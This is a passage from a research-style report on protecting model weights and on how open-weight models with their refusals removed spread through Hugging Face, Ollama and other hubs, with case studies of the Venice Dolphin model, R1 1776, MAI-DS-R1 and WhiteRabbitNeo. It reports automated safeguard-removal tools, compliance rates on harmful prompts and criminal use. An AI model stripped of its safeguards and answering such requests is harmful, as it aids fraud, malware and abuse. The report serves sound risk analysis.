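An organization first needs a list of every copy of the weights, with its location, its owner and the reason for keeping it. RAND treats gathering the copies onto a small number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. The organization then needs more specific controls for each way the weights could leave.

| Way out | Most useful control | What it leaves open |
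|---|---|---|
| Deliberate publication | Approval by a second person who knows what the file contains | Nobody can recall a published copy |
| Repository left public | Private storage by default, with the modification kept apart from the base model | A wrong setting on the modification's own storage |
| Exposed token | Tokens that expire quickly and open one project, plus scans of public code | Tokens in employees' personal accounts, which scans can miss |
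| Employee or partner | Access through software that runs the model but won't hand over the file, with logs | People who need the file itself |
| Intrusion | Encryption and protected hardware | Any unencrypted copy elsewhere |
| Model reachable from the internet | A login requirement and a blocked outside connection | Misuse by people with a login |

Keeping the modification in a separate adapter makes sense when the base model is public, because the company can leave the base on any machine and guard only the adapter. Staff load the adapter for a job and remove it afterward. This fails if engineers save combined copies for convenience. The adapter is also easier to carry off because it is small. If a company limited the data leaving its servers to 10 gigabytes a day, Kimi K3 would take about five months to get out, the larger gpt-oss model about a week, and a 200-megabyte adapter half an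 hour. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits even for very large models, and the limits would do little to protect an adapter.

Encryption protects a stored file from someone who steals the disk, but ordinary computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. In principle, it would let a client run a model on its own hardware without being able to copy the weights, so it could prevent a leak like Miqu.

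RAND sorts its recommendations into five levels according to the attacker they should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. The second level requires an organization to keep weights on servers rather than personal devices, encrypt them in transit and log sensitive access. That seems sufficient for a public model that has only had its refusals removed. But it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company whose modified model contains valuable training would therefore need the third level, which requires several people to approve sensitive access and users to work through an interface designed to prevent copying. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

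Logs help only if someone reads them promptly. If an employee downloads a complete model at night and the company sees the record the next morning, it can still ask why. The record is much less useful after the file has appeared on a model hub.

Deletion dates reduce the number of copies left to guard. A penetration-testing firm could set one for the end of each contract, and a laboratory for the end of each evaluation. Backups complicate this, because a company may not be able to remove one model from an old archive. If it encrypted its copies with a key used only for that project, destroying the key makes those copies unreadable, including any it has lost track of. An unencrypted copy on a contractor's laptop would still work, so the company would have to ask the contractor to return it.

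## How copies multiply on model hubs

A contractor who still has a modified model might upload it to a model hub instead of returning it, or the company might publish it. Anyone can then copy the model without asking either of them. Most of this copying is routine. Some accounts compress thousands of models, whether or not those models still refuse requests. Each copy gets its own page, which its uploader controls.

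### From upload to installation

Suppose a company publishes a modified model with 8 billion weights on Hugging Face. That size is typical, since the modified models in Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) clustered around 8.1 billion weights and 15.8 gigabytes of storage. The upload creates a repository, a page that holds the files and a description. If the description names the model the company started from, other people can trace the lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face this way and found family trees with many generations.

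A file of nearly 16 gigabytes is too large for many home computers to run comfortably. A redistributor therefore downloads the model, compresses it to about four bits per weight and uploads the result, between 4 and 5 gigabytes, to its own repository. It may offer several sizes so users can choose between higher accuracy and lower memory use. Users sometimes request these copies. According to 10a Labs, the largest redistributor takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions with users.

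Compression does not bring the refusals back. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 compressed models and the models they came from on 55 harmful prompts. The compressed models answered 68 percent without refusing, and the originals answered 72 percent. With so few models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other redistributors may then compress the same model with different settings or for different hardware, and their files rarely match. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same level of compression. In 724 of those cases, the publishers had no identical file in common, partly because publishers use different sample texts to decide which weights to round most carefully.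 A search for exact duplicates would miss nearly all of these copies, even though much of their content can be the same. In 23 pairs of copies whose publishers had made different choices of sample text, a median of 81 percent of the comparable bytes matched.

Somebody then uploads a compressed copy of the model to the Ollama registry, which stores models under short names. A programmer writes that name into an application's settings or instructions, and a person installing the application enters one command to have Ollama download and run the model. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using modified models, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and 14 percent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

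By this point there are at least four copies: the company's upload, the redistributor's version, the one in the registry and the one on the user's computer. Deleting the company's page would remove only the first. The user may never have seen that page and may not know that a company made the model.

### Copies on other hubs

Some models also spread to hubs that the company has never used. Lin and colleagues looked for 11,598 models from Hugging Face on five other sites and found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent. Most were on two Chinese hubs, OpenCSG with 2,473 and ModelScope with 1,670. The descriptions there listed Hugging Face as the source. Smaller hubs often mirror Hugging Face's models to attract users, so a model can probably reach them without anyone choosing it specifically.

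Sokhansanj considers other hubs much less important, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. The 1,670 matches suggest that regulation has not kept out all such models. But Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" broadly enough to include some ordinary models that never had safeguards, and a Chinese hub would have little reason to exclude those. They also searched by account and model name, so they would have missed any renamed copies.

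### What 10a Labs counted

The most detailed figures on copying come from the survey that 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese. They also reviewed everything published by 15 prolific producers, which are accounts that remove refusals themselves. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidate repositories.

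OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into five groups: original modified models, compressed copies, merges, datasets for malicious training, and false positives. Removing the false positives left 12,360 repositories, made up of 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges, and 178 datasets.

That is an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but one producer raises the average. It published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, over nine each. Those are less than 6 percent of all the originals and about 22 percent of the copies. Without this producer, the average falls to 1.9. The remaining models probably vary a great deal too, with many copies of the popular ones and none of some others. The average therefore doesn't show how many copies a typical model has, and a company deciding whether to publish a modified model cannot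 use it as a forecast.

These figures count repositories, not distinct models. One repository can hold the same model in several sizes, so there are more files than reported copies. Two repositories can also contain the same weights. If a second account re-uploaded an original unchanged and described it as its own work, the classifier might have counted two originals.

### Who makes the copies

Producers and redistributors are mostly different accounts. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 percent of the producers also redistributed models. The researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinated, and redistributors don't need to coordinate with producers to take models that are already public.

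Many accounts produce modified models, but few produce a lot of them. Sixty-one percent of producers published only one, while 22 accounts made 31 percent of all the originals. Copying is more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the 8,164 compressed copies:

- The largest made 2,905 copies, or 36 percent. Its process is partly automated, and it describes itself as a team.
- The second made 936, or 11 percent. It picked out models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face.
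- The third made 364, or 4 percent. It belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so the modified ones are incidental.

The student also claims to belong to the team behind the largest account. If so, a single team made about 40 percent of the copies, and copying is more concentrated than it appears from the number of accounts.

Sokhansanj found that the same account had the most repositories in September 2025, with 1,593, or 18.5 percent of that study's total. 10a Labs' figure of 36 percent is higher partly because it is the account's share of compressed copies alone. The account's share of all 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs counted would be about 24 percent.

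Concentration of this kind is normal on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of all kinds of models, including image generators. Three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025. One of them, a community that converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor of modified models, with 218 copies. Wang and Buyya found that 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models in their sample had compressed versions from at least two independent publishers. Modified models thus seem to spread through services built for open-weight models in general.

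10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of modified models, because a change at a few accounts would affect more copies than a change at a few producers. This is true of existing copies, but it is less clear that the large redistributors are hard to replace. About a thousand other accounts do the same work, and Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face offers a tool for compressing models. If the largest account stopped, others would probably take over the popular models quickly, but obscure ones might never be compressed.

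### The rise after automated tools

Tools that automate safeguard removal became available in November 2025. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterward. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 over the same period.

The tools probably caused much of this increase, though perhaps not all of it. One tool accounted for 54 percent of the originals published in early 2026. The other 46 percent come to about 155 a month, still well above 89. Some of those may also have been made with that tool, since 21 percent of all the originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them.

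The earlier average also hides growth that was already under way. Lin and colleagues, who included copies, found that the number of new models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, months before the automated tools appeared. Deletions could also exaggerate the rise, because a search in March 2026 would miss models published in 2024 and later removed, while most of the newest models would still have been online.

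Copying seems to have roughly kept pace. Total uploads in early 2026, apparently including copies, peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month. If about 338 of those were originals, each original had around two other uploads. This may be partly because the largest redistributor uses a partly automated process, which can handle more models without much more labor.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the number of modified models on Hugging Face range from a few thousand to more than 15,000. WYSU reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July. An online catalog that tracks such models hourly lists more than 15,000, from over 3,600 authors.

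| Source of the count | Date | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, including copies and some models that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories found by keyword, including copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, plus compressed copies, merges and datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |
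| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags for missing safeguards |
| Online catalog | 2026 | Over 15,000 | Modified models and compressed copies |

The largest difference comes from whether a count includes copies. Only 10a Labs counts originals separately. WYSU's number covers one method of removing refusals, but probably includes copies of the resulting models. If producers had kept publishing 338 originals a month after the 10a Labs survey ended, there would have been only about 4,500 originals by the end of May, counting every method.

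The studies also differ in which models they count. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, including an early model that Mistral itself released without moderation and that people have downloaded about 20 million times. Nobody removed that model's refusals, so it is not a modified model in the sense used here. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay" as well as words such as "uncensored", which could bring in models trained to play characters without any attempt to remove their refusals. Sokhansanj also includes models from 2023, which 10a Labs left out.

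Search methods explain some of the remaining gap. Stokel-Walker's figure depends on tags, so it misses models whose uploaders did not add one. 10a Labs also searched for terms in Chinese and Japanese. The catalog updates hourly, so it can record a model that its owner deletes the next day. It also tracks disappearances, so some listed models may no longer be online.

The sorting also introduces errors. 10a Labs did not have a person check GPT-5's labels or measure how often they were wrong. Lin and colleagues tested such methods on models they had already labeled. Matching keywords was right for 74 percent of the models, and an AI classifier that read the descriptions was right for 85 percent. Their own method, which also considers what each model descends from, was right for 99 percent. The classifier was an older Llama model, so its score is not an estimate of GPT-5's accuracy. Still, the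 results suggest that descriptions alone can mislead a classifier and that lineage is worth checking.

The 3,471 originals are the best available estimate of the number of separate acts of safeguard removal, though they leave out everything before 2024 and after early March 2026. The catalog's total is a better guide to how many versions people have uploaded. Adding the counts together would count many repositories more than once.

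### Copies and downloads

The number of copies is a poor measure of how many people use them. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, while a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million. The 20 most-downloaded accounts hosted 54 percent of the repositories but received 86 percent of the downloads, so most other accounts reached few people.

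Download counts are a rough measure. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented server each day may download it each time, while an office may download it once and share the file. Hugging Face had no download figures for almost a tenth of the repositories. It also cannot count copies that people get from Ollama, which matters because Ollama's name appears so often in applications.

Sokhansanj reports that compressed copies made up 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads, and concludes that most users prefer the full-size models. If so, the thousands of copies that 10a Labs counted would matter less than their number suggests. But the 10.1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the downloads of one account, which 10a Labs identifies as a redistributor of compressed copies. That account had the most repositories in Sokhansanj's data and received 21.5 percent of all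 downloads.

The likely explanation is how repositories were labeled. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags, and counted a repository as full-size if it stated no compression level. Many compressed copies could have been counted as full-size, especially where one repository offered several sizes. The 10.1 percent figure is therefore probably too low, and the preference for full-size models remains unproven.

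### How many came from legitimate organizations

None of these studies shows how many of the 3,471 originals came from legitimate organizations. 10a Labs sorted accounts by what they uploaded and did not try to establish who ran them. Sokhansanj concluded that most providers were individuals or small teams, but based this largely on names on Hugging Face, and could only tentatively link one well-known redistributor to a company registered in Britain.

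An account name is weak evidence of whether a model came from a company or a hobbyist. An employee may upload a company's model from a personal account, and a hobbyist may choose a name that sounds like a company's. The 61 percent of producers who published a single model could include businesses that finished one project or people who tried a new tool once.

Some companies publish such models. Lin and colleagues mention companies that uploaded several series of models for offensive security work and used some of them in commercial products, but they do not give a total for companies. The surveys cover only public repositories, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of privately modified models eventually leaks or gets published. The 10a Labs data also leave out ModelScope and other Chinese hubs.

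The companies' contribution to the spread depends on how often their models are copied as well as how many they made. If they made 5 percent of the originals, or about 174 models, those would have led to about 400 compressed copies at the average rate, or about 1,600 if they were copied as often as the models of the producer with 192 originals. An estimate would have to trace particular company models through their descendants. 10a Labs did this for one model that the AI service Venice.ai commissioned and found 73 copies on Hugging Face.

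## What happened to modified models that companies published

Venice.ai sells online access to AI models, including mainstream ones such as Gemini and several it advertises as uncensored. The model with 73 copies comes from Eric Hartford, who makes Dolphin, a popular family of modified models. Venice commissioned him to remove the refusals from a Mistral model with 24 billion weights.

### The Venice model

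FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces the maker's description, which gives the goal as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B" for use in Venice's service. In it, the maker also pitches the model to businesses, complaining that the companies behind hosted models can change versions without notice, read customers' queries and impose the same rules on everyone. Only the last complaint concerns refusals, and an unmodified open-weight model would solve the other two problems.

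OpenRouter's July 15, 2025 announcement, *New privacy focused provider drop Venice*, advertised a refusal rate of 2.2 percent for the model, compared with 71 percent for Claude and 64 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The announcement treated near-total compliance as a selling point, whether or not the figures are accurate.

The description that FriendliAI reproduces contains no warning about misuse. The description of an experimental compressed copy includes a passage that compares the model to a knife or a gun and says users are responsible for what they generate, but the passage does not prohibit any particular use. Hartford may have edited the description after someone copied it, or FriendliAI may have left the passage out.

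10a Labs counted the 73 copies, all compressed or converted versions, in data that end in early March 2026. The accounts that made them included the largest redistributors. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, so some of the 73 may be gone. New copies have also appeared. Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2026) lists a re-upload from July 11, 2026, and Featherless lists another from September 2.

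Both re-uploads keep the original's Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and redistribution and does not restrict what people use the model for. But Featherless names each uploader, instead of Hartford, as the developer who worked with Venice, which would mislead readers about who had the partnership. The two descriptions are so alike that software probably wrote them, so the uploaders may never have claimed the credit.

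10a Labs also found 77 projects on GitHub that use either Venice's online service or this model. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Venice can cut off projects that use its service, but not those that run a downloaded copy of the model. The count doesn't separate the two, and it may include projects that never used this model, because the service offers 144 models. The WormGPT clone could belong to either group, so it is not evidence that publishing the weights helped a criminal.

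### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove political censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model avoided a forecast and repeated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation, such as export bans.

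Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the model answered them and had lost no skill at math or reasoning. Microsoft, which later released a competing model, found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of math problems in Chinese.

The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's R1 1776 doesn't warn about misuse or mention refusals of harmful requests. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, still refused. In compressed form, it refused most topics involving illegal activity, including fraud and hacking, but discussed drug use and academic cheating, which DeepSeek's own model of that size refused. Perplexity had therefore kept most of the ordinary refusals, at least in this version. Lin and colleagues nevertheless counted R1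 1776 among their uncensored models, where it had the second-most "likes".

Rager and colleagues also found that compression brought back some of the censorship. At 8 bits per weight, the model refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed version would discuss. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version but was running the compressed one in its own service. It fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The compressed models that Lin and colleagues tested did not show this effect overall. A redistributor who compressed R1 1776 could have partly undone Perplexity's work without noticing, and Perplexity's fix would not have reached that copy.

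On November 17, 2025, the page for Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1 listed 12 compressed versions, 11 retrained ones, one adapter and one merge, as well as 48 applications on Hugging Face that used the model. The model had been downloaded 57,030 times in the preceding month. The list records only the kind of change, so it is unclear whether any of the 11 retrained versions removed the remaining refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a 2026 paper, describes other work that removed the political refusals without Perplexity's version, by editing or compressing DeepSeek-R1 itself.

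*R1 1776*, a directory entry on There's AI For That, gives the model's license as MIT, which allows nearly any use. Some copies are stored outside the model hubs. Unity's *Perplexity AI*, a catalog page for a university computing cluster, lists a copy of the smaller version downloaded on February 26, 2025, about a week after the release. The page keeps Perplexity's name but gives DeepSeek's paper as the citation. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, listed no public service offering R1 1776.

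### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft published its own retrained DeepSeek-R1 in April 2025. It too wanted to remove the political censorship, but it also wanted the model to be better at refusing harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training on about 350,000 examples covering topics with reported biases and 110,000 examples from a publicly available safety dataset.

Microsoft then tested the model on 3,300 prompts about censored topics in 11 languages. It answered 99.3 percent of them, the same share as R1 1776. On 320 harmful prompts, it produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or the original model. Microsoft ran these tests itself, but they suggest that a developer can remove political censorship while strengthening other refusals.

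The page prohibits malicious use and advises developers to add content filters, human review and monitoring. It also warns that answers about Chinese politics could break local laws. When the model reached GitHub, which Microsoft owns, the April 17 announcement said it provided "access to previously restricted information" but mentioned neither the safety training nor the warnings (GitHub, 2025).

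Few people seem to have downloaded Microsoft's model. Hugging Face showed 284 downloads in the month before October 18, 2025, and a copy of the page made in August 2026 showed 526 monthly downloads. Perplexity's R1 1776 is the same size, so the difficulty of running such a large model doesn't explain the gap in downloads between the two. Perplexity released its model two months earlier, which may have mattered more than anything Microsoft did about safety.

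No count of the models derived from MAI-DS-R1 is available, and no account of anyone removing its refusals turned up. Someone who wanted a version of DeepSeek-R1 that never refused would have had little reason to start with the one Microsoft had trained to refuse more. At least one compressed copy exists, *MAI DS R1 GGUF*, and its page repeats Microsoft's description of the model.

### A model made for security work

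WhiteRabbitNeo is a family of models for finding and exploiting security flaws. Its founder, Migel Tissera, released the first model in December 2023, and the American company Kindo later bought the project. In their announcement of the sale, Williams and Tissera write that Tissera had argued that somebody needed to build such a model and that building it in public would provide transparency and accountability.

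WhiteRabbitNeo has changed its base model more than once. Version 2 used Meta's Llama 3.1, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps* reports that version 2.5 used Alibaba's Qwen. Kindo's *Introducing WhiteRabbitNeo V3* describes a smaller open-weight model and says the company has worked with hundreds of thousands of users at 1,400 businesses. The successor is named Deep Hat, and Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* still calls it uncensored. Anyone counting the models derived from the project would therefore have to search under both names and several unrelated base models, and no published count does this.

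According to the AI tool directory Beyond the AI, the terms on one early hacking model banned military use, discrimination, exploiting minors and generating false information. The directory's list does not include breaking into computers without permission, the most obvious way to misuse such a model.

Lin and colleagues found discussions of WhiteRabbitNeo on underground forums, where some listings also referred to its website. Criminals had evidently heard of it, but these mentions do not show that anyone used it in a crime.

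### How warnings get lost

On a model hub, a model's warnings appear on its page, separate from the weights. Someone who republishes the model may copy all, some or none of that text to the new page, and people who use the copy through an application may see no description.

Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI, a paid erotic role-play service, had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", apparently to conceal where they came from. The researchers also found 98 open-weight models behind 52 web applications. Of these models, 25 had licenses that restricted commercial use, but 25 of the applications used at least one of these restricted models commercially.

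| Model | Publisher's warnings | Copies or descendants | What reached the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice model | None in one version of the description; a statement of user responsibility in another | 73 copies (early March 2026), plus re-uploads in July and September 2026 | License kept on both re-uploads; wrong developer named in their listings |
| R1 1776 | None | 25 listed descendants (November 17, 2025) | Perplexity's name kept in a university's copy, with a citation to DeepSeek |
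| MAI-DS-R1 | Detailed | At least one compressed copy; no total | Microsoft's description kept in that copy |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | Restrictions on an early model | No count | Unknown |

Two of the four models had few or no warnings in the first place. MAI-DS-R1 had the most, but one copy that repeats Microsoft's description is too little evidence to tell how often copies keep the warnings. They probably keep them most often when someone pastes in the whole original page, since that takes no extra effort.

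### What the publishers could foresee and control

Kindo foresaw misuse of WhiteRabbitNeo. TAICO's *WhiteRabbitNeo* quotes a statement made on the project's behalf that the model "can equally be used by adversaries" to find flaws and develop exploits. An outside expert told SecurityWeek that such tools could be used in attacks and called for strict rules on their use.

Venice and Hartford could have expected both copying and criminal interest. By mid-2025, redistributors had been compressing popular models for years, and the sellers of the original WormGPT had already claimed to use an open-weight model. Neither Venice nor Hartford could have known who would copy their model or what those people would build. Perplexity could also have expected compressed copies, because few people can run a model with 671 billion weights at full size. The return of censorship after compression would have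 been harder to predict, and Perplexity missed it in its own service.

After release, each company still controlled its own services and, in most cases, the model's original page. Perplexity could correct the model it was running, and Venice could replace its default model or close a customer's account. Venice has less control over its model's page, which is in the Dolphin maker's account, and would have to ask him or Hugging Face to delete the model.

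Changes to a model's original page don't reach the copies. In October 2025 Microsoft's page mistakenly said that its model "blocked" 99.3 percent of the prompts on censored topics. By August 2026 the page said "unblocked", but a redistributor who had pasted in the earlier text would still have the error. Microsoft (2025) also added a summary of the training data that December. Two days after the date on that summary, the last provider on OpenRouter stopped serving the model, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. People with their own copies could keep using the model without the provider or the summary.

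### Why these cases give no general rate

The Venice model has 73 copies, about 30 times as many as the average original in the 10a Labs survey. This is weak evidence about company models in general, because 10a Labs picked it as a case study of a well-developed commercial service, and a company model that nobody copied would be unlikely to be studied.

The available counts also measure different things. The 73 are repositories that researchers found by searching, while the 25 for R1 1776 are descendants listed on its page, which can miss uploads that don't name their parent. Size also matters, since at four bits per weight the Venice model takes up about 12 gigabytes, which many home computers can handle, while R1 1776 takes up more than 300. Perplexity and Microsoft set out to remove political censorship, so their models are a poor guide to how far a model spreads after a company removes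 its refusals of harmful requests.

To estimate how often modified models published by companies are copied, researchers would need a list of such models chosen without regard to how widely they spread. They would then have to search for copies of each model in the same way and over the same length of time, and include the models with no copies.

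## What the copies are used for and how much harm they add

A modified copy of a model adds harm only when someone uses it for a harmful purpose and could not have gotten equally good help elsewhere. Researchers have measured how readily modified models comply with harmful requests and have found some criminals using them. They know much less about what those criminals would have done without the models.

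### How often modified models comply

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models, on matters such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and unmodified models with 19.2 percent. (An earlier version of the paper gave 74.1 percent for the modified models, and 10a Labs quotes that figure.)

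Model size made little difference to compliance. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. At four bits per weight, the smaller models take up about 7 gigabytes, so a person with an ordinary computer can run a model that seldom refuses, though its answers may be worse than a larger model's.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different requests. They sent 55 harmful prompts, five on each of 11 subjects, to 84 models without safeguards and 22 safety-trained ones. The models without safeguards answered 69 percent without refusing, compared with 23 percent for the safety-trained models. The rates varied considerably by subject.

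| Subject of the request | Models without safeguards | Safety-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Privacy violations | 76% | 32% |
| Child abuse | 66% | 21% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |

The researchers counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 phrases typical of refusals, so a rambling or useless answer would pass. They also had two AI models rate the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The models without safeguards averaged about 4.2, and the safety-trained ones stayed below 2. These ratings suggest that the answers were mostly on topic, but they don't show that the malware would run or that the fraud would fool anyone.

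Neither study supports a sharp division between models that refuse and models that don't, since modified models still declined at least a fifth of the requests and ordinary models answered about a fifth. A persistent person can probably get more answers from an ordinary model, because models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot study complied far more often when the asker claimed to be a researcher. Someone willing to lie would therefore gain less from a modified model than the gap between 19 and 80 percent compliance suggests.

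### Whether modified models lose ability

Sokhansanj's review of earlier research concluded that removing safeguards did not substantially lower models' scores on general tests, but *Guardrails Under Test* reported that some stripped models do measurably worse. Both can be true because makers use different methods and take different amounts of care. Compression can also reduce accuracy, so the copy on a user's laptop may be weaker than the original for two reasons.

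A weakened model can still be useful to a criminal. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that someone could develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by using an uncensored model for only part of the work. Harassment and crude scams may not require a very capable model.

### What developers build with them

To see how people use modified models, 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that run on one, recommend one or select one by default. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications. General-purpose chatbots made up 37 percent, security tools 16 percent and document-processing programs 16 percent. Another 92 applications offered erotic role-play or storytelling.

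An AI classifier labeled 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It labeled none as harmless, even though about 260 of them process documents. No person checked the labels.

The definition of "malicious" was also broad, covering applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. A tool for authorized penetration testing could fall under "hacking". But 10a Labs counted only 257 security tools and nine malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications must be of other kinds, such as chatbots or erotic role-play.

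Most of these projects seem to have small audiences. GitHub users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars went to 109 applications, all using models from the producer with 192 originals. But stars are a poor measure of use, since at least 110 projects mention connecting to the messaging service Telegram, where one person can run a model for many people who have never installed anything.

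Developers seem to choose models that are easy to install. The Dolphin family powers 499 of the applications, or 30 percent, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its presence in the Ollama registry. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tools for removing safeguards appeared. A surge in the number of modified models is therefore weak evidence that more people are using them.

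Much of the use is probably invisible to researchers. Someone who downloads a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to publish an application on GitHub. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, so most people who wanted one probably ran it on their own machines or used a specialized service such as Venice.

### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues tried to trace malicious services back to the models behind them. They first needed a list of models without safeguards, but many models' descriptions were too incomplete to rely on.

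The researchers collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They then built a graph that linked each model to the models and training data it came from. Using the models' descriptions, they labeled 1,218 as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained. They also labeled 171 datasets, then trained software to infer the remaining labels from the links and descriptions. For example, if a model's page doesn't mention refusals but its maker built it by retraining an uncensored model on harmful text, the software would probably label it uncensored too.

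The list of 11,598 models includes some that never had safeguards. The researchers tested 84 models from the list and judged all of them to be uncensored.

Researchers looked through seven online directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications. Fifty-two of them used at least one model without safeguards. Their services included erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and writing malicious code. One of them, the role-play service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

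The researchers also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Experienced users there taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial chatbots for criminals, and shared scripts for doing so. The listings are good evidence that some criminals want models without safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how much crime results, because there are few of them and they don't identify victims.

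Lin and colleagues define cybercrime broadly, counting erotic role-play and storytelling alongside hacking and malicious code. Erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries, but the researchers also found role-play that sexualized children, which is a serious harm.

Abusive text is harmful in itself, and even a small, unskilled model can write it. Refusal may be the only thing that stops a model from doing so, which means that removing refusals matters a great deal. To attack a company's network, a model must also be good at hacking. The compliance rates in the table measure willingness, so they are a better guide to the spread of abusive text than to the risk of a successful break-in.

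Criminals also don't always need a modified model. The original WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model that had no safety training to remove. An earlier study cited by Lin and colleagues examined 212 malicious AI services and identified only eight underlying models. Some services may have hidden which model they used, but these results suggest that criminals rely on a few convenient models and ignore most of the thousands on hubs.

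### How the base model raises the stakes

Removing refusals adds no new abilities, so modified copies become more dangerous as the original models become more capable. Open-weight models have improved quickly at hacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at it as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with vetted partners for two weeks before publishing its 320 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights would take up about 160 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers but manageable for a small company or an organized criminal group.

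Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected defenders in April because of its hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own and that its safeguards were weak.

In the first of two tests reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the models had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The second test had 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

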